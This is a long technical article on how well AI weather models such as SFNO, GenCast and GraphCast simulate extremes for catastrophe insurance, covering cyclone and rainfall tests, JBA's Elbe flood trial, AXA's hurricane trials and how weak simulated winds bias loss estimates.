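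A spectrum measures how strong the waves are and not how they fit together, so it can miss a physically impossible storm. In a tropical cyclone above the layer of air near the surface, the inward push of pressure roughly balances the outward effect of rotation:

$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{V^2}{r} + fV$$

where $Z$ is the height of a pressure surface, $r$ the distance from the centre, $V$ the wind around the storm, $g$ gravity and $f$ the effect of the Earth's rotation. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, found that Category 5 storms in ERA5 obeyed this balance. Forecasts from FourCastNet broke it within about 200 km of the centre, where the damaging winds are. Newer networks seem to do better on a related check. Chalumeau and colleagues found that two recent Google models link wind and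 pressure in about the same way as ECMWF's analysis does, once the comparison allows for their winds being too weak.

Simulations of whole seasons need tests of their climate instead. The most useful come from UNSEEN (Unprecedented Simulated Extremes using Ensembles), a method for estimating rare events from archives of physics-based forecasts. After checking that the members are independent, the user runs two tests:

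- **Stability.** January rainfall should have the same distribution in simulations that began in October as in those that began in December. If it doesn't, the model is drifting.
- **Fidelity.** The user draws thousands of series from the ensemble, each as long as the observed record, and calculates the mean, standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis of each. The model passes if the observed value of each statistic lies within the middle 95% of the simulated values.

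A model with the wrong climate can pass the stability test if its errors stay constant. The fidelity test can detect those errors, but it is poor at detecting errors in the extremes. With 40 years of data from a bell-shaped distribution, chance alone can shift the measured skewness by about 0.7 in either direction, so models with quite different extremes can pass.

### Why training on squared error flattens peaks

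Training on squared error pulls a network's forecasts towards the average outcome, which discourages strong peaks. Suppose a storm adds 10 metres per second to the wind in one of two neighbouring grid cells. A forecast that puts the full peak in the wrong cell has a squared error of 100 in each cell, or 200 in total. A forecast with no storm has a total squared error of 100, and one that adds 5 metres per second to both cells has a total of 50. Meteorologists call the first case the double penalty, because the misplaced peak counts as an error both where it was forecast and where it occurred.

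Forecasting the average outcome can greatly understate how often rare events occur. If a perfect forecast of the average captures 75% of the variance of a quantity with a bell-shaped distribution, the forecast's standard deviation is 87% of the real one. It then predicts values more than 3 real standard deviations above the mean only about a fifth as often as they occur.

Underestimating the strongest winds was a familiar weakness of the early AI models. Wessel and colleagues cite a 2024 case study of Storm Ciarán, which struck northern Europe in November 2023. In that study, Charlton-Perez and colleagues compared four AI models, including a version of SFNO, with physics-based forecasts. The AI models reproduced the storm's overall structure well but underestimated its strongest winds.

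Generative models such as GenCast have since removed the main cause. They learn to draw one possible outcome at a time, so training doesn't push individual members toward the average. SFNO falls between the two because it is trained on squared error, but only over six hours, when the range of outcomes is still small.

### Removing the strongest cyclones from the training data

Smoothing is a flaw in how some networks learn, and better training can reduce it. A harder problem is whether any network trained on about 40 years of weather can produce an event stronger than any it learned from. Sun and colleagues tested this by training FourCastNet, an earlier version of SFNO, on altered weather records.

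The researchers made five training sets from ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015. The first was complete. The second left out every global snapshot in which the lowest pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hPa, which removed roughly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones. The third, a control, left out the same number of snapshots, 25% of the total, but kept the strong storms. Of the last two, one lacked strong cyclones only in the western Pacific and the other only in the North Atlantic. The researchers trained five copies of the network on each set, 25 in all, and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

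When trained on the complete data or the control set, FourCastNet predicted the deepening of these storms fairly well, though it made them somewhat too weak. When it was trained without the strong cyclones, its predicted storms stopped deepening soon after they reached 988 hPa, and their pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. A Category 5 storm in ERA5 has a pressure below about 970 hPa. When the forecast started with a storm stronger than any in the reduced training set, the network weakened it.

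The network trained without strong cyclones did about as well as the others on global weather, weaker storms and the tracks of the Category 5 storms, so the standard scores did not reveal its weakness.

Networks that lacked strong cyclones in one ocean basin did much better there, because they could learn from similar storms in the other basin. For 3 of 13 western Pacific storms, the network trained without strong western Pacific cyclones matched the one trained on everything. Deep winter storms outside the tropics, which remained in every training set, did not help. Their pressures are just as low, but they draw energy from a different source.

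The experiment is somewhat encouraging for insurers, because it suggests that a network may be able to simulate a Florida storm of a kind that has so far struck only the Philippines. It gives no reason to expect storms stronger than the worst one in the global training data. However, it covers only one older network and one hazard, and removing three whole storm categories from the training data is a harsh test. The networks in actual use learned from many Category 5 storms and would have to extrapolate much less far.

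*Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution* (2024) had earlier tested SFNO itself, using the 2017 storm behind the Oroville Dam emergency in California. The experiment changed the storm's starting conditions to represent a warmer future. A physics-based model kept the difference, but SFNO lost almost all of it within 24 hours. An insurer therefore can't assume that warming the starting conditions of an SFNO simulation will produce the storms of a warmer climate.

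*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) reports a more hopeful result for StormGen, a generative rainfall model. The researchers withheld the 96 storm periods with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey, then used the model to generate 32 versions of each from its first rainfall. Many versions fell within the withheld range, and some came close to the longest and most intense of the real storms. But the researchers also set the model to produce an extreme storm, so the test shows that it can generate storms in that range, but not how often it should.

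### Dubai's rain: new for the region, familiar elsewhere

On 16 April 2024, the United Arab Emirates had its heaviest recorded rainfall. In *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025), the same group examined why some AI models forecast it well. ERA5 shows an average of 60 mm of rain in 12 hours over a 100 km square around Dubai. The highest value for that area in the training data was 33 mm.

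Five days ahead, GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS both predicted more than 50 mm, and GraphCast still predicted over 40 mm eight days ahead. FuXi predicted less than 33 mm five days ahead but 44 mm one day ahead. The researchers attribute FuXi's low five-day figure mainly to smoothing, because the event's lack of precedent would have affected the one-day forecast too.

A network could succeed here in two ways. It could extrapolate, learning from weaker storms near Dubai and extending the pattern. Or it could learn from equally strong storms of the same type elsewhere, which the study calls translocation. The training data contained many such storms between 20°N and 50°N, the wettest with 126 mm in 12 hours. GraphCast's and AIFS's predictions for Dubai also depended on conditions across a large part of the globe, so their training could in principle have carried information from one region to another.

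The evidence for translocation is indirect, because Sun and colleagues did not retrain GraphCast from scratch without the distant storms, but a second test supports their view. They took the five wettest comparable storms of 2020 to 2023, each with roughly 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours, which is near the top of the global range but still inside it. GraphCast's five-day forecasts reached only 30 to 60 mm. The model therefore did badly on storms that were rare everywhere, although it had done well on a storm that was new to Dubai.

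*Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*, by Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, reports rain-gauge totals of 144 mm in 24 hours at Dubai Airport and 259.5 mm at the wettest gauge. The gauge and ERA5 figures cover different areas and periods, but floods respond to local rain, so a network can match ERA5 closely and still give a flood model far too little water.

### Record heat, cold and wind

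Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, studied the same question on a much larger scale. For each land grid cell and calendar month, they took the record value in ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017 and looked for later values that broke it. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records for 2020 alone. They compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics forecast.

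Over all weather in 2020, the AI models beat HRES on wind and, except for Pangu-Weather, on temperature. But on record-breaking events, HRES beat all of them at nearly every lead time. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated their intensity, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the record. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the networks behave as if their predictions had a soft cap, and that they have a structural problem with extrapolation.

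Averaging explains some of this shortfall. If a perfect average forecast captures 75% of the variance, then on days that turn out 4 standard deviations above normal it predicts 3 on average, and on days that turn out 6 above it predicts 4.5. The shortfall grows with the size of the extreme even though there is no upper limit on what the forecast can predict. Van Velthoven and colleagues make this point, and Wessel and colleagues argue that it is unfair to compare an average with a single physical simulation.

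But averaging doesn't explain why HRES was more accurate. Given what forecasters know at the start, a single run of a perfect model and the real weather are two independent draws from the same distribution. On days chosen because the weather was extreme, the single run is on average no more extreme than the mean of many runs, and its random scatter makes its typical error larger. A perfect model's mean should therefore be more accurate than one of its runs, even for record-breaking weather. HRES's advantage must come from something else, such as better information, a warm bias, or flaws in the AI models or in the data used to judge them.

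When Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison on a coarser grid, the temperature results depended on which dataset they treated as correct. In two-day forecasts of heat and cold records from ERA5, all three AI models beat HRES when scored against ERA5, but HRES did best when scored against ECMWF's analysis. For wind records, HRES had smaller errors than the AI models with either dataset and at every lead time. The case against the AI models is therefore much weaker for temperature than for wind, which matters more to a property insurer.

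These records are also less rare than they sound. In a stable climate, any given January has a 1-in-40 chance of beating the previous 39. A model that handles typical records well has therefore been tested only at roughly the 1-in-40 level for one place and month, and a 1-in-200-year loss is much rarer.

### What generative models have changed

Zhang's team tested only deterministic models and is now testing probabilistic ones, according to Physics World. Two other groups published tests of probabilistic models in October 2026, and both found that AI ensembles now forecast record heat better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.

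Wessel and colleagues studied WeatherNext 2 and the operational version of GenCast over land in 2022. Depending on lead time, 39–45% of heat records were hotter than every member of the ECMWF ensemble, compared with 9–21% for the AI ensembles. A simple statistical correction reduced ECMWF's figure to 9–16%, so much of its problem was a correctable bias, but the AI models still scored better on extremes. The gap between ECMWF and the AI models was smaller for records measured at 5,778 weather stations, where 62–63% were hotter than every ECMWF member and 50–52% were hotter than every AI member.

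The choice of reference dataset also affected this study's results. ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records for 2022 and ECMWF's analysis contained 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both. When the forecasts were scored against ERA5, the AI models no longer led consistently, and on some scores they had no lead.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested forecasts at the old record and at steps beyond it, measured in standard deviations of the yearly extremes for each month. For heat two days ahead, four AI ensembles improved on ECMWF's threshold-weighted score by 18–34% at the record and by 55–62% at two standard deviations beyond it. This is weaker evidence against a cap than it looks, because only 28 observations were that extreme, some probably from the same heatwave, and ECMWF's ensemble predicted such heat about eight times too often. The growing lead may reflect ECMWF's false alarms more than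 the AI models' ability to extrapolate.

Three of the four AI ensembles forecast record winds better than ECMWF two days ahead, and the fourth, a small version of GenCast, did 29% worse than ECMWF. At ten days, WeatherNext 2 predicted the most extreme winds about five times as often as they occurred. An insurer that estimated the risk by counting the ensemble members with such winds would overestimate it, whereas smoothing leads to underestimates.

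With tropical cyclones too, a model can forecast position well and strength poorly. Chalumeau and colleagues found that FGN, the network behind WeatherNext 2, gave better track probabilities than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they could score in 2025. For storms from 2021 to 2023, Nvidia's FourCastNet3 did better than ECMWF's ensemble on 58%, and GenCast did better than it on 68%. But GenCast made the strongest winds too weak in short and medium-length forecasts. FourCastNet3's strongest winds were closer to those in ERA5 for about the first six days, although it scored worse than GenCast on the cyclone region as a whole.

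Agreement with ERA5 is a low standard here, because ERA5 understates the peak winds of cyclones. FGN and the operational GenCast received extra training on ECMWF's sharper analysis, but their peak winds were still too weak. Peak winds in ECMWF's ensemble stayed within 10% of the analysis. AXA's hurricane work needed a separate wind correction for this reason.

*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 73 peer-reviewed studies and was less favourable to AI models than the October papers. It found that AI models did better on most temperature extremes and on cyclone tracks, while physics-based models generally did better on peak intensity and record-breaking events. The review excluded preprints, and almost all the record-breaking tests it covered used deterministic models, so it doesn't contradict the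 newer results on heat. Its conclusion about intensity fits the newer evidence on cyclone winds.

The review also points to a remedy in systems that combine AI with physics, which often keep the strengths of both. In one study of the July 2023 floods in northern China, a regional physics model gave useful warnings of 400 mm of rain 8.5 days ahead when Pangu-Weather supplied the surrounding weather, compared with 3 days when a conventional global model did. An insurer could generate thousands of storms with a neural network and rerun the worst in a regional physics model. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, where Zhang works, also suggests adding simulated extremes to the training data (KIT, 2026).

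Researchers can also search for such extremes deliberately. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) looked for small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona that would send it west into the US coast, as Hurricane Sandy went in 2012. The resulting storm had a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. This is a good way to find stress scenarios, but it doesn't give their probability because it searches for a chosen outcome.

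### Can more members make up for a limited network?

Supporters of huge ensembles answer doubts about the extremes with results from HENS. Only 0.6% of observed temperatures fell outside its range, compared with 5.8% for ECMWF's 50 members. Ten days ahead, some HENS members also captured the 2023 Kansas City heatwave, which the smaller ensemble missed. This is good evidence that SFNO's members don't all collapse towards an average.

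It is much weaker evidence about probabilities, because an ensemble that is too wide will also contain nearly everything that happens, while giving extreme outcomes far too much weight. Users therefore have to check reliability and the threshold-weighted score as well as the range. Performance on the heat of 2023 is also little evidence of performance on hurricanes, since AI models do best on temperature.

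It also doesn't settle whether a network can produce events more extreme than those in its training data. If it can't, even a 10,000-member ensemble won't include them. In the removed-cyclones experiment, Sun and colleagues ran 255 forecasts of each storm from each starting stage, using five copies of the network and 51 starting states. When the training data had no strong cyclones, none of the forecasts reached the storm's observed lowest pressure. The few that reached 970 hPa did so because the simulation was becoming unstable and about to break down.

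Nobody appears to have published the same experiment for the full SFNO used in HENS, for FourCastNet3 or for Atlas. Training five copies of SFNO without the strongest storms would take about 20,000 GPU-hours, or roughly $40,000 at $2 per GPU-hour, and the 34 published checkpoints could serve as the comparison. Researchers could remove only Category 5 storms at first, then lower the limit one category at a time to find out how far such a network can extrapolate.

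## From simulated winters to flood losses: JBA's trial on the Elbe

The Elbe flows from the Czech mountains across Germany to the North Sea, and about 25 million people live in its basin. In the winter of 2023–24, floods there affected about 221,000 people, the second-highest number for any winter since 1981. Ashcroft and Poulston ask how much worse that winter could have been.

JBA estimated the 221,000 by running the season's weather through its catastrophe model and adding up the people living where the water was more than 20 cm deep. The simulated winters also went through JBA's models, so a consistent error in the flood depths or the population map should affect both sides of the comparison similarly.

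*Winter flooding in the Elbe* (Ashcroft, Poulston and colleagues, 2025) attributes the high river flows mainly to ground that was already saturated after a wet 2023. No single extreme storm caused the flooding. Berlin had its highest winter rainfall on record, but its wettest day did not rank among the top five years. An insurer would want to know what would have happened if a major storm had hit such wet ground.

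### Making 1,008 winters

JBA and Nvidia used HENS, with eight start dates from 9 to 16 November 2023. For each date they made nine starting states, one unperturbed and eight from adding and subtracting four bred vectors. They then ran every state with 14 of the published SFNO checkpoints, as Poulston and colleagues explain:

$$8 \times 9 \times 14 = 1{,}008$$

Each simulation ran to 29 February 2024, but the team left out the November days and analysed only December to February. By the start of December, the simulated weather had had at least two weeks to drift from the real weather.

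Nvidia's published sample configuration does not match this design. It sets 144 members per start date, which would give 1,008 members with seven dates, but the dates in the file run from 9 to 16 November. It also sets 678 six-hour steps, or 169.5 days, which would carry the simulations into late April, whereas Nvidia's text gives 112 days. The file may be a template or a leftover from another run, so the peer-reviewed design is the safer guide for repeating the trial.

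### Adding the rain

SFNO does not predict rainfall, so the trial needed a second neural network to estimate it from 20 of SFNO's variables at each six-hour step. Nvidia calls this network a diagnostic model because it works out a missing quantity from the simulated weather without affecting SFNO's later steps. Such a network takes little compute to train, and users can attach it to several weather models without retraining them.

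The rain network also adds its own errors. It learned from ERA5, but in the trial it received SFNO's output, which may differ subtly from ERA5 after three months of rollout. Almeida and colleagues suspected a similar mismatch when SFNO did badly on extreme rain in Pakistan. The network also learned ERA5's rainfall on a 28 km grid, which smooths out the most intense local downpours.

For the historical comparison, Poulston and colleagues ran the same rain network on ERA5's past weather instead of using rain gauges or ERA5's own rainfall. This is a sensible way to isolate SFNO's errors, but it hides errors in the rain network. If the network makes every heavy storm 20% too dry, it will do so in both the simulated and the "historical" winters, and the two will still agree.

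### From rain to rivers, and from rivers to people

JBA's river model for the peer-reviewed work is GR4J, which turns daily rain and temperature into daily river flow. It treats the ground above each point on a river as a store of water. Let $x_1$ be the store's capacity, $S$ the water already in it, and $P$ the day's rain after evaporation. The amount the ground absorbs is

$$P_s = \frac{x_1\left(1-(S/x_1)^2\right)\tanh(P/x_1)}{1+(S/x_1)\tanh(P/x_1)}$$

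The remaining rain, $P - P_s$, flows toward the river. If the store is full, $P_s$ is zero and all the rain runs off. In catchments that are often below freezing, an extra module holds water as snow and releases it when the snow melts.

The team ran the GR4J model for 1,362 catchments. Where good river gauges existed, they adjusted the model's parameters to fit the measured flows. The median score was 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match. For catchments without good gauges, they used the parameters of the gauged catchment most similar in size, slope, climate, soil and land cover.

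This calibration ties the chain to real measurements. It can also compensate for part of a steady error in the rain network, since the parameters adapt to the rain the model receives. It probably compensates much less for errors in the rarest storms, which barely affect the fit.

To estimate how many people would be affected, JBA passed the river flows to its flood-depth model, JFlow. JFlow solves the shallow water equations, which describe how a layer of water spreads over the ground, to calculate the depth at each location. JBA then overlaid a population map and counted the people in places where the depth exceeded the 20 cm threshold. An insurer would use a map of its insured buildings instead. JBA has published estimates of people affected but no figures for insured losses.

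### What the simulated winters produced

In the most extreme members, peak river flows were at least 50% higher than in the real winter at all five major cities JBA examined. The worst simulated winter affected up to three times as many people as the real one, or roughly 660,000.

That winter had one large flood, from a storm in late January that caused more than 98% of the season's impact. The fourth-worst winter had three smaller floods in quick succession between mid-December and mid-January, which together affected over twice as many people as the real winter did. The real winter had two floods in late December and early January, and another in early February.

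The "three times" figure is the maximum of 1,008 simulations, so it depends partly on the ensemble's size. An insurer would learn more from the share of simulated winters that were worse than the real one. JBA plotted all 1,008 in order of impact, but neither JBA nor Nvidia gives that share in its text.

### Why one flood makes the next one worse

Sequences of storms matter in GR4J because wetter ground absorbs less of the next storm's rain. Suppose the ground can hold 300 mm of water and is half full when three storms arrive, each bringing 40 mm of rain. If little water drains or evaporates in between, the first storm sends 12 mm towards the river, the second 16 mm and the third 20 mm, about two-thirds more than the first.

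A catalogue that draws each flood independently would miss this. It would also make winters with several floods too rare, because a wet winter makes every flood in it more likely. Suppose a place averages 0.3 floods per winter. If floods arrive independently, three or more should happen in one winter about once in 280 years. If instead one winter in four is wet and averages 0.9 floods, while the others average 0.1, the overall average is still 0.3, but a winter with at least three floods comes about once in 63 years.

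How floods are grouped can also change who pays. Reinsurance contracts often have an hours clause, which treats all losses within a set period as one event. Under a 504-hour (three-week) clause, floods in late December and early January could count as one event and a February flood as another. If the reinsurer pays only for losses above $50 million per event, it would pay $70 million if $120 million of flood losses counted as one event, but nothing if they were split into three events of $40 million each.

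Whole simulated seasons naturally include sequences of events. Poulston, Ashcroft and colleagues (2025) stress in *Flood risk from AI-based, seasonal weather forecasts for the River Elbe* that their flood events come in "seasonally coherent blocks". Some existing catalogues also account for sequences. JBA Risk Management's *A global perspective on inland flooding using a Global Flood Event Set* describes a catalogue built by simulating rainfall, then river flow, and only then picking out the events, which can last for weeks. The conventional statistical method that JBA used as a benchmark for the Elbe also keeps the order of storms from real seasons, though this limits it to sequences close to those in the record.

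The AI chain has two weaknesses of its own. At Dresden, the simulated winters had too many wet spells that lasted only one day, so the ground may have had too little time to become saturated. The river model also treats each catchment separately and does not simulate a flood wave travelling downstream or filling a floodplain. Poulston and colleagues therefore consider their results less applicable to "prolonged multi-peak events". JBA's fourth-worst winter was such an event. If the original trial used the same river model, as seems likely, that winter's impact is less certain than that of the winter with one big storm.

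### How well the winters match the record

JBA's 2025 account included almost no validation. The peer-reviewed paper, published in July 2026, includes a good deal of validation for rain and river flow, and the results are mostly encouraging.

The simulated winters were slightly too dry and too warm, but both errors were within half a standard deviation of the historical record. River flows were also somewhat low. The tendency for heavy rain to hit two places at once weakened with distance much as it did in the historical data, which matters to an insurer covering buildings across the basin.

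Poulston and colleagues also compared the AI rainfall with their statistical benchmark, a conventional method that varies past storms. The benchmark overestimated extreme rain, and by more for rarer events. They think this is because it repeats the few very rare storms in the record too often. The AI winters were closer to the historical estimates, although they tended to have too much extreme rain at the drier sites and too little at the wetter ones.

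For these comparisons the team fitted a Gumbel distribution to the wettest day of each winter. This sets the shape parameter $\xi$ to zero, which avoids unstable fits to 44 years of data. Because the shape is fixed, the test could miss a simulated tail that is too heavy or too light, and a 1-in-200-year loss depends on that tail.

The paper's evidence for new kinds of storm comes from a map of rainfall patterns. The team reduced each day of extreme rain to two numbers that captured about two-thirds of the variation in the historical patterns, then divided the resulting plane into cells. The AI winters reached 80.9% of the cells, the benchmark 50.1% and the historical record 18.8%. There were 1,008 AI winters and only 44 in the record, so the AI winters would be expected to fill more cells. The benchmark had 1,000 winters, which makes the gap there more informative. But a faulty model could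 also fill many cells with storms that could never happen, and Poulston and colleagues treat the figure only as a measure of variety.

A referee for Poulston and colleagues asked how anyone could know that the method generates thousands of "right answers" rather than thousands of "wrong answers". Ashcroft, in *Response to reviewers for Ashcroft et al*, agreed that this was a key open question. The team had originally compared simulated storms with one from 2003, which was in SFNO's training data. In response, they switched to a storm from December 2023, which was not in the training data, and still found simulated storms with a similar structure. This is a useful check on one rainfall pattern, but the team did not examine the pressure and wind fields that produced the rain.

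They could not trace the dry bias either, because they had not saved the rain network's 20 input variables. Ashcroft reports that in preliminary work on other regions, the bias was wet in some places and dry in others, and varied by season. A correction that works for the Elbe in winter may therefore fail elsewhere.

The historical river flows in the tests were also simulated, using GR4J and the network's rain, so the agreement on extreme floods is partly agreement between two runs of the same models. The paper does not test flood depths or the number of people affected. These are the last steps before calculating a loss, and they still have little published validation.

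### One autumn behind every member

All 1,008 members start from the same week, so they cannot by themselves give an annual flood probability. A correlation of 0.01 between members would reduce them to the equivalent of about 91 independent winters.

The team wanted a year outside SFNO's training, validation and test data, which left about six years to choose from, and they had the resources to run eight start dates. They kept the dates close together because they did not know how SFNO would behave over three months. Ashcroft accepts that an operational version would need a wider range of dates.

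There is direct evidence that the shared autumn affected the simulated winters. November 2023 fell during an El Niño, when the Southern Oscillation Index, a measure based on air pressure across the Pacific, is usually negative. The team checked the index and found that the members varied widely, but their average stayed slightly negative throughout the winter. Comparing them with the 1980–2024 average therefore mixes SFNO's errors with the effects of that autumn, and some of the dry bias could come from either.

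The peer-reviewed study did vary the state of the ground. It combined each simulated winter with the modelled soil and river conditions on 1 December of 43 years, giving 43,344 seasons of river flow. This is a good way to separate the effect of wet ground from that of the weather, but it reuses the same 1,008 weather sequences 43 times, so it adds no new storms.

The shared start is less of a problem for the original question. By January, a simulation retains little of the detailed weather of mid-November, so the wet ground is probably the clearest difference between 2023–24 and another winter. The trial is best read as a stress test of how that wet ground would respond to many plausible winters.

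### Has JBA put the method into a commercial model?

As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that JBA has used this work in a product. In announcing it, JBA Risk Management (2025) wrote that it "has explored" the use of AI in its catastrophe models, although its managing director also spoke of "integrating" Nvidia's technology to give clients better views of risk. In January 2026, heise online listed JBA among the insurance companies using Earth-2 but did not specify a product.

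Two months later, JBA Risk Management (2026) released a major update of its Global Flood Model. The announcement covers new flood maps, faster processing and events for future climates, but not AI-generated weather or Earth-2. JBA creates the future events by adjusting its river and rainfall series using changes projected by conventional climate models. JBA Risk Management's *Global Event Sets* attributes the company's catalogue of more than 15 million events to "statistical and physical modelling methods".

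Work on the AI method seems to be continuing. Poulston and colleagues still call it a proof of concept, but they withhold the full code because of its "proprietary nature and competitive interest", and Ashcroft, replying to the referees, refers to generating event sets for all of Europe. JBA could be using the simulations internally or for individual clients without announcing it.

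## From simulated storms to hurricane losses: AXA's trials

AXA is developing its own catastrophe models to evaluate the risks in its portfolios, and Meynadier and colleagues used hurricanes to test whether an AI weather model could supply the storms for them. Like JBA, they ran SFNO with HENS. A hurricane model needs the peak wind at each building, which is much harder to get from a coarse global network than the rain over a whole river basin that a flood model needs.

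In its trial, AXA reran past hurricanes to see how else they might have unfolded, and simulated hurricane seasons that never happened. Most of the public detail comes from Nvidia's article on the work, which explains the settings but gives almost no numerical results.

### Rerunning past hurricanes

AXA chose hurricanes from after 2017, outside SFNO's training period, so the network had not already seen how they ended. It started ensembles at several points in each storm's life:

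| Start of the simulation | What the run can show |
|---|---|
| Two days before the storm forms | Whether the network can produce the hurricane at all |
| The day it forms | How the track and strength develop from a weak circulation |
| Two days after it forms | How much a better-defined storm narrows the range of tracks |
| Two days before landfall | Where else the storm could have come ashore |
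| One day before landfall | How wrong the winds are when the position is nearly right |

Nvidia explains that the early starts cover the build-up to the storm and the later ones refine the forecast. Using several dates also helps to identify the source of an error. If the winds are too weak even in runs that start a day before landfall, a bad forecast of the storm's path is unlikely to be the cause.

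The simulations continued for about 15 days after landfall or until the hurricane dissipated. AXA then compared the simulated tracks and winds with the record.

Hurricane Milton in October 2024 was a good test because it formed in the southwestern Gulf of Mexico and headed for Florida. That path is unusual for the region and month, so a catalogue made by varying past storms would have few examples to start from. The HENS runs reproduced Milton's track, but their surface winds were somewhat too weak. In runs from some checkpoints, the storm reached other parts of Florida and the southern US coast. An insurer could run those alternatives through a loss model to estimate what they would have cost.

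How useful such alternatives are depends on how quickly the tracks spread apart. *Anomalous Diffusion of Tropical Cyclones Observed in Huge Ensembles of Hindcasts* measured this for 34 storms in the 7,424-member HENS dataset. If storms followed a random walk, the typical distance between members would grow with the square root of time, so it would be twice as large after four days as after one. If each member kept moving in its own direction, the distance would be four times as large. Some HENS storms came close to the second pattern, and the study concludes that track forecasts are appreciably more uncertain than earlier estimates suggested. HENS also reproduced how real storms deviate from the shortest path between their start and end points, which is some evidence that its tracks wander realistically.

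### Simulating seasons that never happened

To estimate how often hurricanes strike, AXA needed storms that didn't all come from the same few starting states. Its procedure was:

1. Start simulations every two weeks through the hurricane season, using initial conditions from various years. June and September favour different storms, and one year can be much more active than another.
2. Run each simulation for only six weeks. Nvidia says this limits the effect of model bias, since each new start returns the network to real weather.
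3. Discard the first seven days, so that the members partly lose their resemblance to the starting state.
4. Record the hurricanes that form during the next four weeks. Without this rule, a storm already present on the starting date would turn up in nearly every member.

That leaves a final week, which presumably gives late-forming storms some time to reach land. But a storm that forms on the last day that counts and takes ten days to cross the Atlantic would still be at sea when the simulation ends, so the method may miss some landfalls.

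The four-week windows also overlap, because a new one starts every two weeks. Most dates in the season fall into two windows, so anyone calculating an annual rate has to halve the storm count. A 26-week season needs about 13 starts, which simulate 78 weeks and yield two seasons' worth of storms. At the speed of HENS, 10,000 such seasons would take about 4,700 GPU-hours.

Nvidia reports that the simulated tracks correspond strongly to those in IBTrACS, the international archive of observed tropical cyclones, and cover a wider range that includes the observed tracks. The agreement is encouraging, but the wider range is weaker evidence, as it was for JBA's rainfall patterns. A better test would compare landfall rates along each stretch of coast, by storm category. Meynadier and colleagues planned such a comparison, but neither they nor Nvidia published the numbers.

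Nvidia says conventional catalogues can't capture how likely one hurricane is to follow another, and this design only partly solves that problem. Two storms in the same four-week window share an atmosphere, so the model simulates the connection between them. If the modeller builds a season by joining windows from different years, the connection between an August storm and an October storm is lost. Joining windows from the same starting year would preserve some of it, but SFNO doesn't include sea temperatures, which would carry the effect of a very warm Atlantic through the season.

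### Finding the hurricanes in the maps

SFNO's output is a series of weather maps, and another program has to find the hurricanes in them. AXA compared several trackers, which Nvidia doesn't name. In their later study of cyclone forecasts, Chalumeau and colleagues used TempestExtremes, a common choice. On maps 12 hours apart, with their settings, it works like this:

- It looks for a point of lowest pressure at sea level. The pressure must rise by at least 2 hPa in every direction within 5.5°, or about 600 km.
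- It checks for a warm core, which distinguishes tropical cyclones from winter storms. Warm air takes up more room, so the layer between the 500 and 300 hPa pressure surfaces must be thickest near the centre and at least 6 metres thinner within 6.5° of it.
- It joins the centres on successive maps into a track if the storm has moved no more than 12° between them. The track must last at least 54 hours, with winds of at least 10 metres per second on five or more maps.

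These thresholds affect the hurricane rate directly. In the HENS cyclone study, researchers ran TempestExtremes with its standard settings on ERA5 for summer 2023. It found 73.5% of the recorded tropical cyclones, and 14.2% of its detections were false. After the researchers adjusted the thresholds, it found 91.8%, and 10% of its detections were false. Overall, the standard settings gave about 14% too few storms and the adjusted ones about 2% too many. The adjusted result looks a little better than it should, because the researchers tuned and tested the thresholds on the same summer.

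The effect on losses is probably smaller than 14%, since the storms that trackers miss are mostly weak. Chalumeau and colleagues selected only storms that reached hurricane strength, and their tracker found 94.4% of those in ERA5. But the network's winds are too weak, so a minimum wind speed can exclude storms that should count as hurricanes. An insurer should check how the storm count changes with the threshold.

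### Why the winds are too weak

A hurricane's strongest winds blow in the eyewall, a ring of thunderstorms around the calm centre. At Florida's latitude, one of SFNO's grid cells is about 25 km wide. Suppose the wind is 50 metres per second across a 10 km wide eyewall and 35 on either side of it. The average over 25 km is

$$\frac{10 \times 50 + 15 \times 35}{25} = 41 \text{ metres per second}$$

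Even a perfect forecast on that grid would therefore show a much weaker storm. ERA5, SFNO's training data, has the same flaw.

Training can weaken the storm further. Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) attribute the weak cyclones in AIFS, ECMWF's AI model, to both the coarse grid and deterministic training in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*. ECMWF's *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts* adds that the smoothing generally improves global accuracy scores and helps with tracks. A developer who chose a network by those scores could easily pick one that makes hurricanes too weak.

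Nvidia doesn't say how large the wind error was in AXA's trial. For comparison, Maier-Gerber and colleagues found that AIFS, which also runs at about 0.25°, underestimated cyclones' maximum winds in 2025 by almost 29 knots (15 metres per second) on average.

### What weak winds do to a loss

Damage increases much faster than wind speed. A simple assumption is that it grows with the cube of the gust speed. If the true gust is 50 metres per second and the model gives 45, the estimated damage is

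$$\left(\frac{45}{50}\right)^3 = 0.729$$

of the true figure, so a 10% error in the wind understates the damage by about 27%. An error of 15 metres per second, like the average one in AIFS, would understate it by 66%.

A deductible can make the percentage error in the insurer's own loss even larger. Suppose a 50 metre-per-second gust does $80,000 of damage to a house. An estimate based on a gust of 45 metres per second would put the damage at about $58,300. With a $10,000 deductible, the insurer would expect to pay $48,300 rather than $70,000, or 31% less.

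The cube is an assumption, and real vulnerability curves differ between buildings. They must flatten near the top, because a house can't lose more than its full value. At moderate speeds, the curve may be steeper than a cube. If damage began only above 25 metres per second and grew with the cube of the excess, the same 10% error would understate damage by 49%.

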